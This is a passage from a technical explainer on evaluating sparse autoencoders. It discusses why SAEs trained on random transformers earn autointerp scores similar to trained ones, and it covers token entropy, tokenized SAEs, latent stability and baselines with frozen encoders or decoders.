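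Scores also varied with layer depth and model size. In the three smallest models, scores fell in later layers. They did not decline overall in Pythia-1B, but they appeared to fall in the later layers of the trained Pythia-6.9B. This may be because the later layers of a large trained model represent more complicated things, which are harder to describe than a single word. If so, an SAE could score lower for finding the kind of feature that researchers are looking for.

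Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which makes the scorer's task easier. But when they trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with twice as many latents as dimensions instead of 64 times as many, and four active latents per token instead of 32, the autointerp scores stayed similar. Something other than dictionary size may therefore explain the rise.

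### What the latents of a random model respond to

The latents themselves look less alike than the scores. Heap and colleagues print the top examples for nine latents from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, three from each version. In all nine cases, the examples share one active word or piece of a word. A few of them, with one latent from the trained model for comparison:

| Version | Layer | Active in the top examples | Start or gist of the description |
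|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 | 16 | "Fest" | The beginning or end of a proper noun or foreign word |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 12 | "small" | Adjectives describing size |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 20 | "Stark" | People or entities with authority over something |
| Trained | 8 | "Development", after "Economic" | Economic concepts, development and business |

The latent for "Stark" is active in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark", which have only the letters in common. The trained model's latent seems to depend on context, since the top examples all involve economic development. But the trained model also has latents for single words, such as one in its first layer that is active on "Security".

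Several descriptions of the random versions' latents are poor. The latent for the word "Stark" should be about the easiest to describe, but the explainer described it as nouns for people and entities that possess or have authority over something. Naming the repeated word would probably have scored better. A better explainer might therefore raise the random networks' scores even closer to the trained model's, or above them.

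Fuzzing can also give a bad description a high score. For one latent in the first layer of the trained model, the printed examples all contain words beginning with "Kre", such as the surnames Kreikas and Kreber. The explainer described prefixes or words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition, return or renewal, and this description scored 0.961. The scorer could presumably still tell a marked "Kre" from marks on unrelated words easily, even though the description gave the wrong meaning.

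Nine latents are too few to estimate how common single-token latents are. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to, and latents in the random versions tended to be more concentrated on a few tokens.

### Does the result depend on the settings?

Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with different settings. For Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, they trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got qualitatively the same results, so too little SAE training is unlikely to explain why the trained models failed to stand out. For Pythia-160M, they varied the number of latents from 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions and tried 16 and 32 active latents per token. The order of the versions did not change.

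The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds only for Pythia-70M, probably because each version of that model took about an hour on one GPU, compared with about 70 hours for Pythia-6.9B. For the larger models, they have no direct estimate of how much the scores would change with new random weights or retrained SAEs.

The most informative of these checks used very small SAEs on Pythia-1B. They were clearly worse at reconstruction than the standard SAEs but had similar autointerp scores, on both trained and random models. So the score can fail to distinguish two very different SAEs even on a trained network, and its failure to distinguish trained from random networks seems to be part of a more general insensitivity.

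Autointerp can, however, detect an SAE that has barely been trained, at least in deep layers. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only one million tokens, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and fell sharply in later ones.

### Why loss recovered cannot be compared

Heap and colleagues also found that standard measures of reconstruction, such as explained variance, were broadly similar for trained and random models. The noise-input control often had much lower explained variance. One common measure, loss recovered, makes no sense for a random model. It compares how well the network predicts the next token in three situations:

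loss recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_original)

H is the network's prediction loss, and lower is better. H_original is the loss of the unmodified network, H_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H_zero is the loss when zeros replace them.

Suppose a trained network has a loss of 2.5 with its original activations, 2.9 with the SAE's reconstruction and 10.5 with zeros. The loss recovered is 7.6/8, or 0.95, so the reconstruction preserves most of what the activations contribute to prediction. A random network's activations make no comparable contribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving every token the same probability results in a loss of about 10.82. Suppose the random network does slightly worse, at 10.90, and its loss is 10.88 with the reconstruction and 10.82 with zeros. The formula gives −0.06/−0.08, or 0.75, which is a respectable-looking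 score even though the SAE has preserved three-quarters of the loss that the random network's activations add.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem in SAEBench by comparing the network's output with its own original output, whether or not that output was any good. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL score = 1 − KL_SAE / KL_zero

KL_SAE and KL_zero measure how far the network's output diverges from the original when it runs on the reconstruction and on zeros, respectively. Suppose these are 0.3 and 6.0 for a trained network, and 0.01 and 0.05 for a random one. The score, 1 − KL_SAE/KL_zero, is then 0.95 for the trained network and 0.80 for the random one, even though the reconstruction changes the trained network's output much more in absolute terms. With real SAEs, the trained network also had both a significantly higher score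 and a higher absolute divergence.

### A narrower claim in the revised version

Heap and colleagues released the first version of their paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It reported that random and trained transformers produce "similarly interpretable SAE latents", and that SAEs may therefore give only limited insight into what a network has learned to compute.

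The January 2026 revision has a new title and makes a more modest claim. Heap and colleagues now say that aggregate scores can be surprisingly similar "under certain conditions", and they treat this as a limitation of the evaluation methods. They state that they are not claiming SAEs find no more in trained transformers than in random ones. A high average score is insufficient evidence that an SAE has found complex, learned computations.

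The experiments support the revised claim much better than the original one. They compared average scores, and two SAEs can have the same average but very different latents, as in the example with 70% single-token latents. The printed latents suggest that the SAEs for the trained and random models differed in this way. To support the original claim, Heap and colleagues would have needed to show that the trained model's latents were no more informative about its computations than those of the random versions. An autointerp score cannot show this, because it does not depend on anything the network computes after the SAE's layer.

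### The SAEBench comparison

The first version of this work prompted Karvonen and colleagues to run their own comparison as part of SAEBench in March 2025. They trained two sets of TopK SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one on the trained model and the other on the step-0 version. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, and they used 100 million tokens to train each one.

SAEs on the trained model did significantly better on most of the metrics. The difference was especially clear in two tests that use labelled data. The first, sparse probing, measures how well the latents most associated with a concept, such as a profession or a language, identify text with that concept. The second, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on skewed data. If the data contains only male professors and female nurses, for example, the classifier relies partly on gender to identify professions.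 The researchers then switch off a few latents related to gender and measure how much the classifier improves on balanced data.

On these supervised tests, the SAEs from the random model did about as well as the plain residual stream, or worse. The random model's residual stream still contained a lot of information. Classifiers that used all of it were right 84% of the time, compared with 94% for the trained model. Many of the concepts have obvious vocabulary, and a random network does not erase the differences between words.

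The random model scored better on one metric, targeted probe perturbation, in which researchers switch off the latents most relevant to one category and check whether the classifier for that category gets worse while the others stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the classifiers on the random model were less accurate to begin with and the metric measures changes in accuracy. A classifier that depends on a few telltale words may also be easier to disable. If the random model's classifier recognises dentists mainly by the word "dental", switching off one latent might be enough.

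Several SAEBench metrics could not be used on random models. The unlearning test, for example, removes a model's knowledge of a subject and checks whether the model does worse on questions about it, but a random model has no knowledge to remove.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies' autointerp results are close, although their overall conclusions seem to differ. In SAEBench, the trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the random model's, and both scored much higher than the individual coordinates of the residual stream. The clear differences between the trained and random models were in other metrics, most of which Heap and colleagues did not use.

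There were many differences in method:

| | Heap and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues (SAEBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Random versions | Two re-randomised, one step-0 | Step-0 |
| Models | Five sizes of Pythia | Pythia-1B |
| Layers | Several per model | Layer 10 |
| Latents per SAE on Pythia-1B | 131,072 | About 16,000 |
| Scoring task | Fuzzing; later also detection | Detection |
| Measure | AUROC | Accuracy |
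| Explainer and scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the choice of detection over fuzzing may partly explain the difference. But Heap and colleagues also report detection results for all five model sizes in the revised version of their paper, and the trained and random versions again look similar, so the task alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The number of latents per SAE doesn't seem decisive either, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from their very small SAEs on the same model.

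Sampling noise could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Chanin estimates that a single SAEBench run per SAE is enough to detect a real difference of 0.02. Each comparison by Heap and colleagues used only 100 latents per SAE, so noise could easily hide a difference that small. Trained networks may have a small, consistent advantage that one study could detect and the other could not.

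A slight difference in SAEBench accuracy can also hide a larger difference in the descriptions. Ten of the 14 test passages are random, and the latent is usually inactive in them. If the scorer correctly rejects all ten and accepts a share h of the four activating passages, the accuracy is

accuracy = (10 + 4h) / 14

An SAE scores 0.886 if its descriptions let the scorer recognise 60% of activating passages, and 0.857 if they let it recognise 50%. Because a ten-percentage-point difference in recall changes the score by less than 0.03, a slightly higher score for the trained model could reflect noticeably better descriptions.

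The choice of random network is harder to rule out. SAEBench used only the step-0 version, while Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised networks with weights of a realistic size were more like the trained model on several measures. If SAEBench had included a re-randomised version of Pythia-1B, the trained model's advantage might have been smaller, at least in reconstruction. Sparse probing and spurious correlation removal would probably be less affected, because changing the size of random weights doesn't add any information about professions or gender.

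## Why can a network that has learned nothing yield interpretable features?

A network with random weights still preserves the identity of the token it is processing. An SAE trained on its activations can therefore find single-token latents, which are easy to describe and earn high scores.

### Each token keeps its own direction

A random network uses the same embedding every time "&" occurs, even if that embedding is a list of random numbers. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the vector at an "&" can still depend heavily on that embedding many layers later.

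Random embeddings are also easy to tell apart. The residual stream of Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles. Their cosine is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary can therefore have its own direction, with little overlap between them. This is an extreme case of superposition, with far more directions than dimensions and only one token present at each position.

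An SAE can reconstruct such vectors well by assigning latents to individual tokens. Heap and colleagues show one such latent, from layer 28 of a re-randomised Pythia-6.9B that kept its trained embeddings. It is active on "&", the explainer described it as the ampersand symbol, and its fuzzing score was a perfect 1.000. A latent for "vegetables" in layer 24 of the version with random embeddings scored 0.960. These examples help answer the question left open by Bricken and colleagues' one-layer experiment, because more than 20 layers of random mixing did not make every latent hard to describe.

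An untrained network can yield interpretable features partly because of its vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from letter sequences that occur often in text, so many tokens are whole words or familiar pieces of words. A latent that activates on one token therefore often matches something people already have a name for.

Heap and colleagues point out that carrying the input forward is arguably a basic form of computation, which the SAE may be describing faithfully.

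### What happens without consistent embeddings

Suppose "the" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus. In an ordinary random network, the vectors for all 10,000 occurrences contain the same embedding. In the noise-input control, which has trained weights, each occurrence starts from a different random vector. These vectors have no more in common with one another than with the vectors for any other word, so the SAE can't find a direction for "the".

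The control's latents still activate when an activation vector happens to lie close enough to their directions, but the words at those positions have nothing in common. The explainer gave vague descriptions, such as "function words" or "punctuation marks", and the 16 control latents that Heap and colleagues print average a fuzzing score of 0.49. A high score therefore requires a consistent link between the text and the vectors, which random weights can preserve but trained weights cannot create from noise.

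But the control may not remove every pattern. For two of its latents in layer 28, all ten printed passages begin at the start of the network's input, so these latents may respond to a token's position, which the noise does not hide. Their descriptions cover only parts of speech and punctuation, and their scores were 0.506 and 0.435.

### How random layers could preserve sparse structure

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses, which could both be true, about why a random network's activations suit an SAE. The input may already contain sparse features in superposition that random layers preserve. Random layers may also amplify this structure or even create it.

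The case for preservation starts with a short derivation. Suppose an activation vector x has the form

x = Dz + ε

where z lists the strengths of the features and is mostly zeros, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and ε is a little noise. If a layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W, the result is

Wx = W(Dz + ε) = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying x by W leaves the list z unchanged, whether or not W was learned. Each feature gets a new direction, given by a column of WD, but is active at the same tokens with the same strengths. An SAE trained on Wx would need a different dictionary, but its latents could be active on the same text and receive the same descriptions.

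For example, suppose three features in a two-dimensional space have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the last is active, with strength 5, then x = (3, 4). Let the rows of W be (1, 2) and (−1, 1). W maps the three directions to (1, −1), (2, 1) and (2.2, 0.2). Wx is (11, 1), which equals 5 × (2.2, 0.2), so one feature with strength 5 still accounts for the whole vector.

Token embeddings fit this model exactly at the network's input. Each column of D is the embedding of one token, and z is zero except for a 1 in the entry for the current token.

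W may not preserve the structure, because it may turn two directions until they almost coincide, or shrink one until the noise hides it. The derivation also covers only matrix multiplication, whereas a transformer layer applies nonlinear functions and mixes the vectors of different tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore passed 10,000 samples of toy data through a small random MLP. The data had three sparse features represented in two dimensions, so most points on a plot lay along separate arms. The arms were still visible in the output, with fewer points between them, which suggested that the random network might be amplifying the structure as well as preserving it.

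### Do random layers create sparsity?

To test amplification, Heap and colleagues generated 256-dimensional vectors from 512 features, with about five features active in each vector. They passed the vectors through a two-layer MLP with random weights and trained separate SAEs on the inputs and outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features.

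SAEs trained on the synthetic inputs recovered the true features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was intermediate. The network's outputs have no known features for comparison, so Heap and colleagues measured superposition indirectly, by how sparse an SAE's latents could be while explaining a given amount of variance.

SAEs trained on the inputs could be much sparser for the synthetic data than for the Gaussian vectors. Most of this difference disappeared when SAEs were trained on the outputs. The random MLP's outputs looked fairly sparse even when its inputs were Gaussian.

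Heap and colleagues also applied the procedure to the embedding matrices of Pythia models and to GloVe vectors, an older set of word vectors learned from which words occur together. They show plots for GloVe. The GloVe vectors differed less from Gaussian vectors than the synthetic data did, and passing either GloVe or Gaussian vectors through a random MLP again made sparse reconstruction easier.

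These results are consistent with amplification, but the indirect measure can also improve when there are no sparse features. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. For example, multiplying Gaussian vectors with equal variance in every direction by a large square matrix of independent random numbers puts about 89% of the variance in half of the directions. An SAE can then ignore many directions and still explain most of the variance, although the vectors remain Gaussian. The MLP's nonlinear step makes its outputs more complicated than this, but the experiment does not separate amplification from this stretching.

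The MLPs also lacked attention and a residual stream, and the word-vector experiments used only one random seed. Heap and colleagues do not determine which hypothesis matters more in random transformers.

Amplification alone could not produce high autointerp scores. If a network turned pure noise into perfectly sparse activations, its latents would still activate on unrelated words, and no description would predict when. Random layers may make token directions easier for an SAE to isolate, but the link between latents and text has to come from the input.

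### Measuring how many tokens a latent responds to

If this explanation is right, the latents of random networks should respond to fewer different tokens than those of trained networks. Heap and colleagues tested this with token entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, and the sum is over all tokens where the latent is active. If all the activation falls on one token, then p_t = 1 and H = 0 bits. If it falls equally on eight tokens, each share is 1/8 and H = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If one token has 90% of the activation and ten others have 1% each, H is about 0.8 bits, so a few stray activations don't change the result much.

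Heap and colleagues calculated the shares from the top-activating examples given to the explainer, so a latent that is weakly active on many other tokens can still have an entropy of zero. Their printed values are all below 1 and seem to be rescaled, so they are useful for comparison but aren't in bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. The individual latents that Heap and colleagues print for Pythia-6.9B show the same pattern. These are averages over 16 latents from the trained model, 48 from its three random versions and 16 from the noise-input control:

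| Version | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–28 | Fuzzing score, layers 0–8 | Fuzzing score, layers 12–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Noise-input control | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

In this small sample, the random networks' later-layer latents have higher scores and much lower entropy than the trained model's. A comparison of average scores would favour the random networks in those layers because their latents are simpler.

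Entropy and score are more informative together. In the random versions, latents with higher entropy generally had lower scores. This relation was weaker in the trained model because some latents were active on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. One responds to parts of surnames (entropy 0.639, score 0.900) and another to numbers in addresses and formal documents (0.414 and 0.957). Of the 16 printed latents from the trained model, nine have an entropy above 0.4, and four of those score above 0.8. None of the 48 from the random versions has an entropy above 0.37.

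### Why high entropy is not enough

The noise-input control has high entropy throughout, although its latents have no describable meaning. A latent that activates at random will activate on many different tokens, so high entropy alone does not show abstraction.

A latent can also have high entropy because it tracks something structural. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that some unusually active latents track position in the text or part of speech. A latent for nouns covers thousands of tokens without representing any particular subject. Sun and colleagues also found that these latents change with depth, from structural in early layers to semantic in the middle and output-related at the end. Rising entropy in the last layers may therefore have causes other than growing abstraction.

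Conversely, a latent can have low token entropy and still depend on context. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in text about machine learning. Its entropy is close to zero because it is active on a single token, so token entropy cannot distinguish it from a latent that is active on every "the". A simple additional check would be to measure the share of the token's occurrences on which the latent is active. This share would be near 100% for a latent that depends only on the token and much lower for one that also depends on context.

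*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether a surface rule, based on features such as exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, punctuation or local syntax, is enough to explain a latent. The judge looks for the best common explanation of ten of the latent's strong activations. A latent counts as semantic only if a single concept best explains at least six of the ten examples and no surface rule alone is sufficient. This test can reject both random activity and a latent for capitalised words, which token entropy might rate highly. But it depends on the judge's reading of the strongest activations, so it has some of the same weaknesses as an autointerp score.

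### How many latents in trained networks depend on tokens?

Single-token latents are common in trained networks too. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

Dooms and Wilhelm identified such latents by giving the network each vocabulary token by itself, after the usual start-of-text marker, and recording which latents became active. In layer 8, 76% of the latents became active for at least one lone token. The researchers then used the results to predict which tokens would activate each latent in other input. The top prediction was right for 39% of the latents that a lone token could activate (about 30% of all latents), and at least one prediction was right for 66% (about 50% of all latents).

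The 76% figure overestimates the share of single-token latents, since a latent for economic development might also be active on the word "development" alone. The remaining 24% looked more semantic when Dooms and Wilhelm examined them. These figures all come from SAEs for one small model, so they may not hold for larger models.

Dooms and Wilhelm give two reasons why SAEs learn so many of these latents. First, the last few tokens determine much of the activation vector, even in later layers. In GPT-2 small, the vector the network produced from only the last three tokens was generally a good approximation of the one it produced from the whole text. Second, some short sequences are vastly more common than others, and the loss favors reconstructing the most common ones. Suppose "the" makes up 4% of all tokens, while a certain concept is present at one token in 100,000. If a latent for each reduced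 the error by the same amount at every token where it was active, the latent for "the" would reduce the average error 4,000 times as much.

Both reasons also apply to a random network. The frequencies come from the text, and the current token may determine even more of the vector when the network has learned nothing about context.

More latents make the problem worse. Dooms and Wilhelm found that in larger SAEs, fewer individual tokens strongly activated each latent. An SAE with enough latents can give each common token its own latent.

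Larger and newer models also have many latents that depend on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that just 30 tokens accounted for more than half of a latent's total activation in 30% to 78% of the latents tested, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The researchers had selected latents that seemed related to reasoning, not a random sample, but one might have expected such latents to depend less on particular words.

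### Giving the tokens a separate path

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy, the tokenized SAE, adds a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here t is the current token and W_lookup(t) is its vector in the table. Training initialises this vector to the activation the network produces for the token alone, then adjusts it. The table supplies a basic reconstruction of the token, so the latents can specialise in what the context adds. The table affects only the reconstruction, and the encoder works as before.

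When Dooms and Wilhelm tested tokenized SAEs this way on GPT-2 small, fewer than 5% of the latents were active on any lone token. These SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. In a blind comparison, the two researchers rated 20 latents from each SAE for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. With tokenization, the average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for the standard design. They caution that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

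Dooms and Wilhelm tested only trained networks. If single-token latents explain most of the high scores on random networks, a lookup table should capture much of what an SAE learns from those networks, and the remaining latents should score lower.

### Latents that respond to spelling

Some latents cover many tokens but still respond only to how words are written. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests that these are especially common among latents that do not reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. Many latents are unstable in this way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents.

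*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. For each latent in one SAE, it checked how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, defined as a latent whose dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. About 8% to 10% of latents were unstable, meaning they had a match in at most 5% of the other SAEs, and roughly half were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95%.

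Among latents with a detection score above 0.7, the descriptions of unstable and stable latents differed clearly. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent activated on words starting with "El", while a typical stable one activated on reflexive pronouns or on phrases such as "no longer".

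Token entropy does not separate the two groups cleanly. Both contain low-entropy and high-entropy latents, and some of the stable latents respond to a single word. Many single-token latents in a trained network are reproducible, and a latent for words starting with "El" can cover many tokens without representing anything abstract.

Unstable latents also contributed less to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off latents from each group and measured how much worse the network predicted text. They switched off four times as many unstable latents, because those are active less often, but the predictions still worsened much less.

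They then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Detection scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. This is surprising if the latents simply correspond to tokens, because a random network's embeddings are fixed, so every SAE could find the same ones.

One possible explanation is that the SAEs had too few latents. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while each SAE had 16,384 latents, so many tokens had to share latents. In a trained network, Dooms and Wilhelm found that rarer tokens share latents with tokens of similar meaning. Random embeddings have no such groups, so each SAE might group the tokens differently. The random networks of Heap and colleagues contain latents that seem to group tokens arbitrarily, including one whose description lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". But those SAEs had more latents than there are tokens,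 so a shortage of latents cannot be the whole explanation. The number of active latents may also matter, because a TopK SAE must use 32 or 64 latents at each token even if one would be enough to identify it.

Researchers could test this explanation by training several SAEs on the same random network, each with more latents than tokens and only one or two latents active at a time. If the explanation is right, most latents should correspond to single tokens and reappear across the SAEs.

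## What happens when the dictionary is random and the network is trained?

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. This random-dictionary baseline measures how much a score depends on training the SAE. Heap and colleagues instead trained ordinary SAEs on random networks, a control that measures how much the score depends on training the network.

The two tests therefore support different conclusions. A trained network's activations reflect what it has learned, and even a random direction picks up some of that. If an SAE with random weights scored as well as a trained one, that would mean only that what the trained SAE learned doesn't raise the score. The network could still have learned a great deal.

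### Random directions in 2023

In an early comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found that learned SAE latents scored higher on average than random directions and the network's own coordinates. In a related 2023 experiment on an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, latents from a 2,048-latent SAE had higher simulation scores than the layer's neurons or random directions.

That comparison could have been unfair, because a latent has a threshold and a plain direction does not. Training almost always makes a latent's constant in b_enc negative, and ReLU then sets small activations to zero, which removes much of the interference from other features. The researchers therefore gave the random directions a negative constant and a ReLU, but the directions' scores on a mixture of strong and random passages did not noticeably improve.

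The researchers also removed the constants from the learned latents. On the mixture, these latents still scored higher than neurons and random directions, so the threshold alone did not explain their advantage. But on random passages, they became almost useless for predicting activations.

### Three partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, returned to the question with much larger SAEs. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

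- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder trains as usual.
- In the frozen encoder, the matrix W_enc keeps its random starting values. Training sets only the decoder and the threshold above which each latent is active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction that has moved too far. The encoder trains as usual.

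The experiments used SAEs trained on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 500 million tokens for each SAE. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents and the Llama SAEs had 131,072. The main designs were BatchTopK, ReLU and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the network's activations, which favours the directions in which the activations vary most. On layer 12 of Gemma, matching the covariance raised the explained variance of the BatchTopK version from 0.43 to 0.57.

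The autointerp scores come from 200 latents sampled from each SAE at an L0 of 160, excluding latents that were almost never active. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 top-activating passages. It then used the description to judge whether each of 100 passages activated the latent: 50 that did, at varying strengths, and 50 random passages that did not. The score is the accuracy of these judgements, so guessing gives 0.5.

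### What each baseline scored

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three results. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, while the editing figure and apparently the interpretability figure come from the soft-frozen decoder.

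The separate results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B look less uniform:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Autointerp score | 0.90 | 0.88 | No average in the text | About 0.79 at most |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
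| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The limit of 0.79 for the frozen encoder comes from Korznikov and colleagues' report that roughly 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. If all of these had perfect scores and the rest scored 0.7, the average would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. The real average is probably much lower. For example, it would be 0.66 if the better latents averaged 0.8 and the others 0.6.

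By the same reasoning, the fully trained SAE's average of 0.90 means that at least two-thirds of its latents scored above 0.7. They were therefore more than twice as likely to pass 0.7 as latents with a random encoder.

The soft-frozen decoder did almost as well as the fully trained SAE. The 0.02 gap comes from a single run with 200 latents per SAE, and sampling noise alone could explain it. The test also used only random negatives, so it would probably have missed a loss of precision in the soft-frozen latents.

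Korznikov and colleagues also read the passages that activated the best-scoring latents in their samples. Several of these latents matched abstract ideas, such as words expressing kindness, phrases about future events and deadlines, and names of sports teams. These examples show that partly random SAEs can contain such latents, but not how common the latents are.

### Probing and causal editing

In SAEBench's sparse probing test, a classifier using only the latent most associated with each concept had an accuracy of 0.72 with the fully trained SAE and 0.64 with the frozen encoder. Guessing gives 0.5, so the gains were 0.22 and 0.14. The fully trained SAE's advantage over every baseline was larger when the classifier used five latents.

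Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, with tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will correlate with some of them by chance. This could explain the frozen encoder's result, since its latents respond to random directions. It explains the other two baselines' results less well, because training determined when their latents are active.

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without affecting others. Researchers take the latents active on "Paris", replace some of their values with those from "Tokyo", and run the network on the result. The edit succeeds if the network outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. Training determines which latents to replace, so a group of latents can produce the change even if none represents a country by itself.

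The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. The frozen decoder scores 0.55, so its gain over that baseline is only about a quarter of the fully trained SAE's.

On Llama 3 8B, the causal editing test barely separates good SAEs from useless ones. One JumpReLU baseline with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, and its latents classified text at chance. It still scored 0.485 on the test, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The small differences between SAEs on this model are therefore weak evidence that the baselines work well.

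### A frozen decoder doesn't freeze the activations

An autointerp score depends on which text activates a latent, and the encoder alone determines that. The decoder affects the score only by influencing what the encoder learns in training. In Chanin's shuffling test, for example, the score stayed the same when every latent had the wrong dictionary direction.

For autointerp, an SAE with a frozen random decoder is therefore only partly random. Its encoder trains on 500 million tokens and can learn to activate a latent on any kind of text where the latent's direction improves the reconstruction. If texts about football have similar activation vectors, the same few random directions will help reconstruct all of them, and the encoder can learn to activate those latents on football. Their descriptions would be accurate even though no dictionary direction had changed.

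Encoder and decoder weights differ even in ordinary SAEs. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) compared each latent's encoder weights with its dictionary direction and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. The replication also found a large group of very rarely active latents that had almost the same encoder weights as each other but different dictionary directions. Such latents can be active on the same text and get the same score even though their dictionary directions differ.

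The frozen encoder is a stricter test of autointerp because it randomises the part of the SAE that the score depends on. It is also the closest of the three to the random directions with thresholds in the 2023 experiment, and in both cases learned latents scored clearly higher. The 2023 and 2026 results therefore both indicate that learning when latents should be active improves an SAE's autointerp score.

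About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, although their directions were never trained. Training adjusted their thresholds but could not have aligned their directions with a concept. The high scores probably come from the network, whose activations are similar for similar texts. A latent whose random direction happens to point towards a cluster of these activations will be active mostly on one kind of text. An autointerp score of 0.7 for a single latent is therefore poor evidence that the SAE learned a concept.

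### How far a direction can move at a cosine of 0.8

The soft-frozen decoder was the baseline closest to the fully trained SAE, and it is also the least random of the three. Suppose one of its latents starts in direction u, and the network represents a feature in direction v, at right angles to u. During training, the latent's direction can become

d = 0.8u + 0.6v

This vector has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with u is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with the feature's direction is 0.6. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The constraint therefore allows a latent whose cosine with the feature is about 29 times that of a typical random direction.

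In general, if a direction must keep a cosine of at least τ with its start, its cosine with a direction at right angles to that start can reach √(1 − τ²):

| Required cosine with the start | Possible cosine with a learned direction | Multiple of the typical random cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 29 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 2 |

Some latents can get slightly closer to the feature v because they start closer to it. Among 73,728 random starting directions, the closest would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with v. That latent could reach a cosine of 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × √(1 − 0.09²), or about 0.67.

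Korznikov and colleagues use a different calculation to argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot learn meaningful directions. They estimate the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any latent. For one latent this is at most

exp(−nτ²/2) = exp(−2304 × 0.8² / 2) ≈ 6 × 10⁻³²¹

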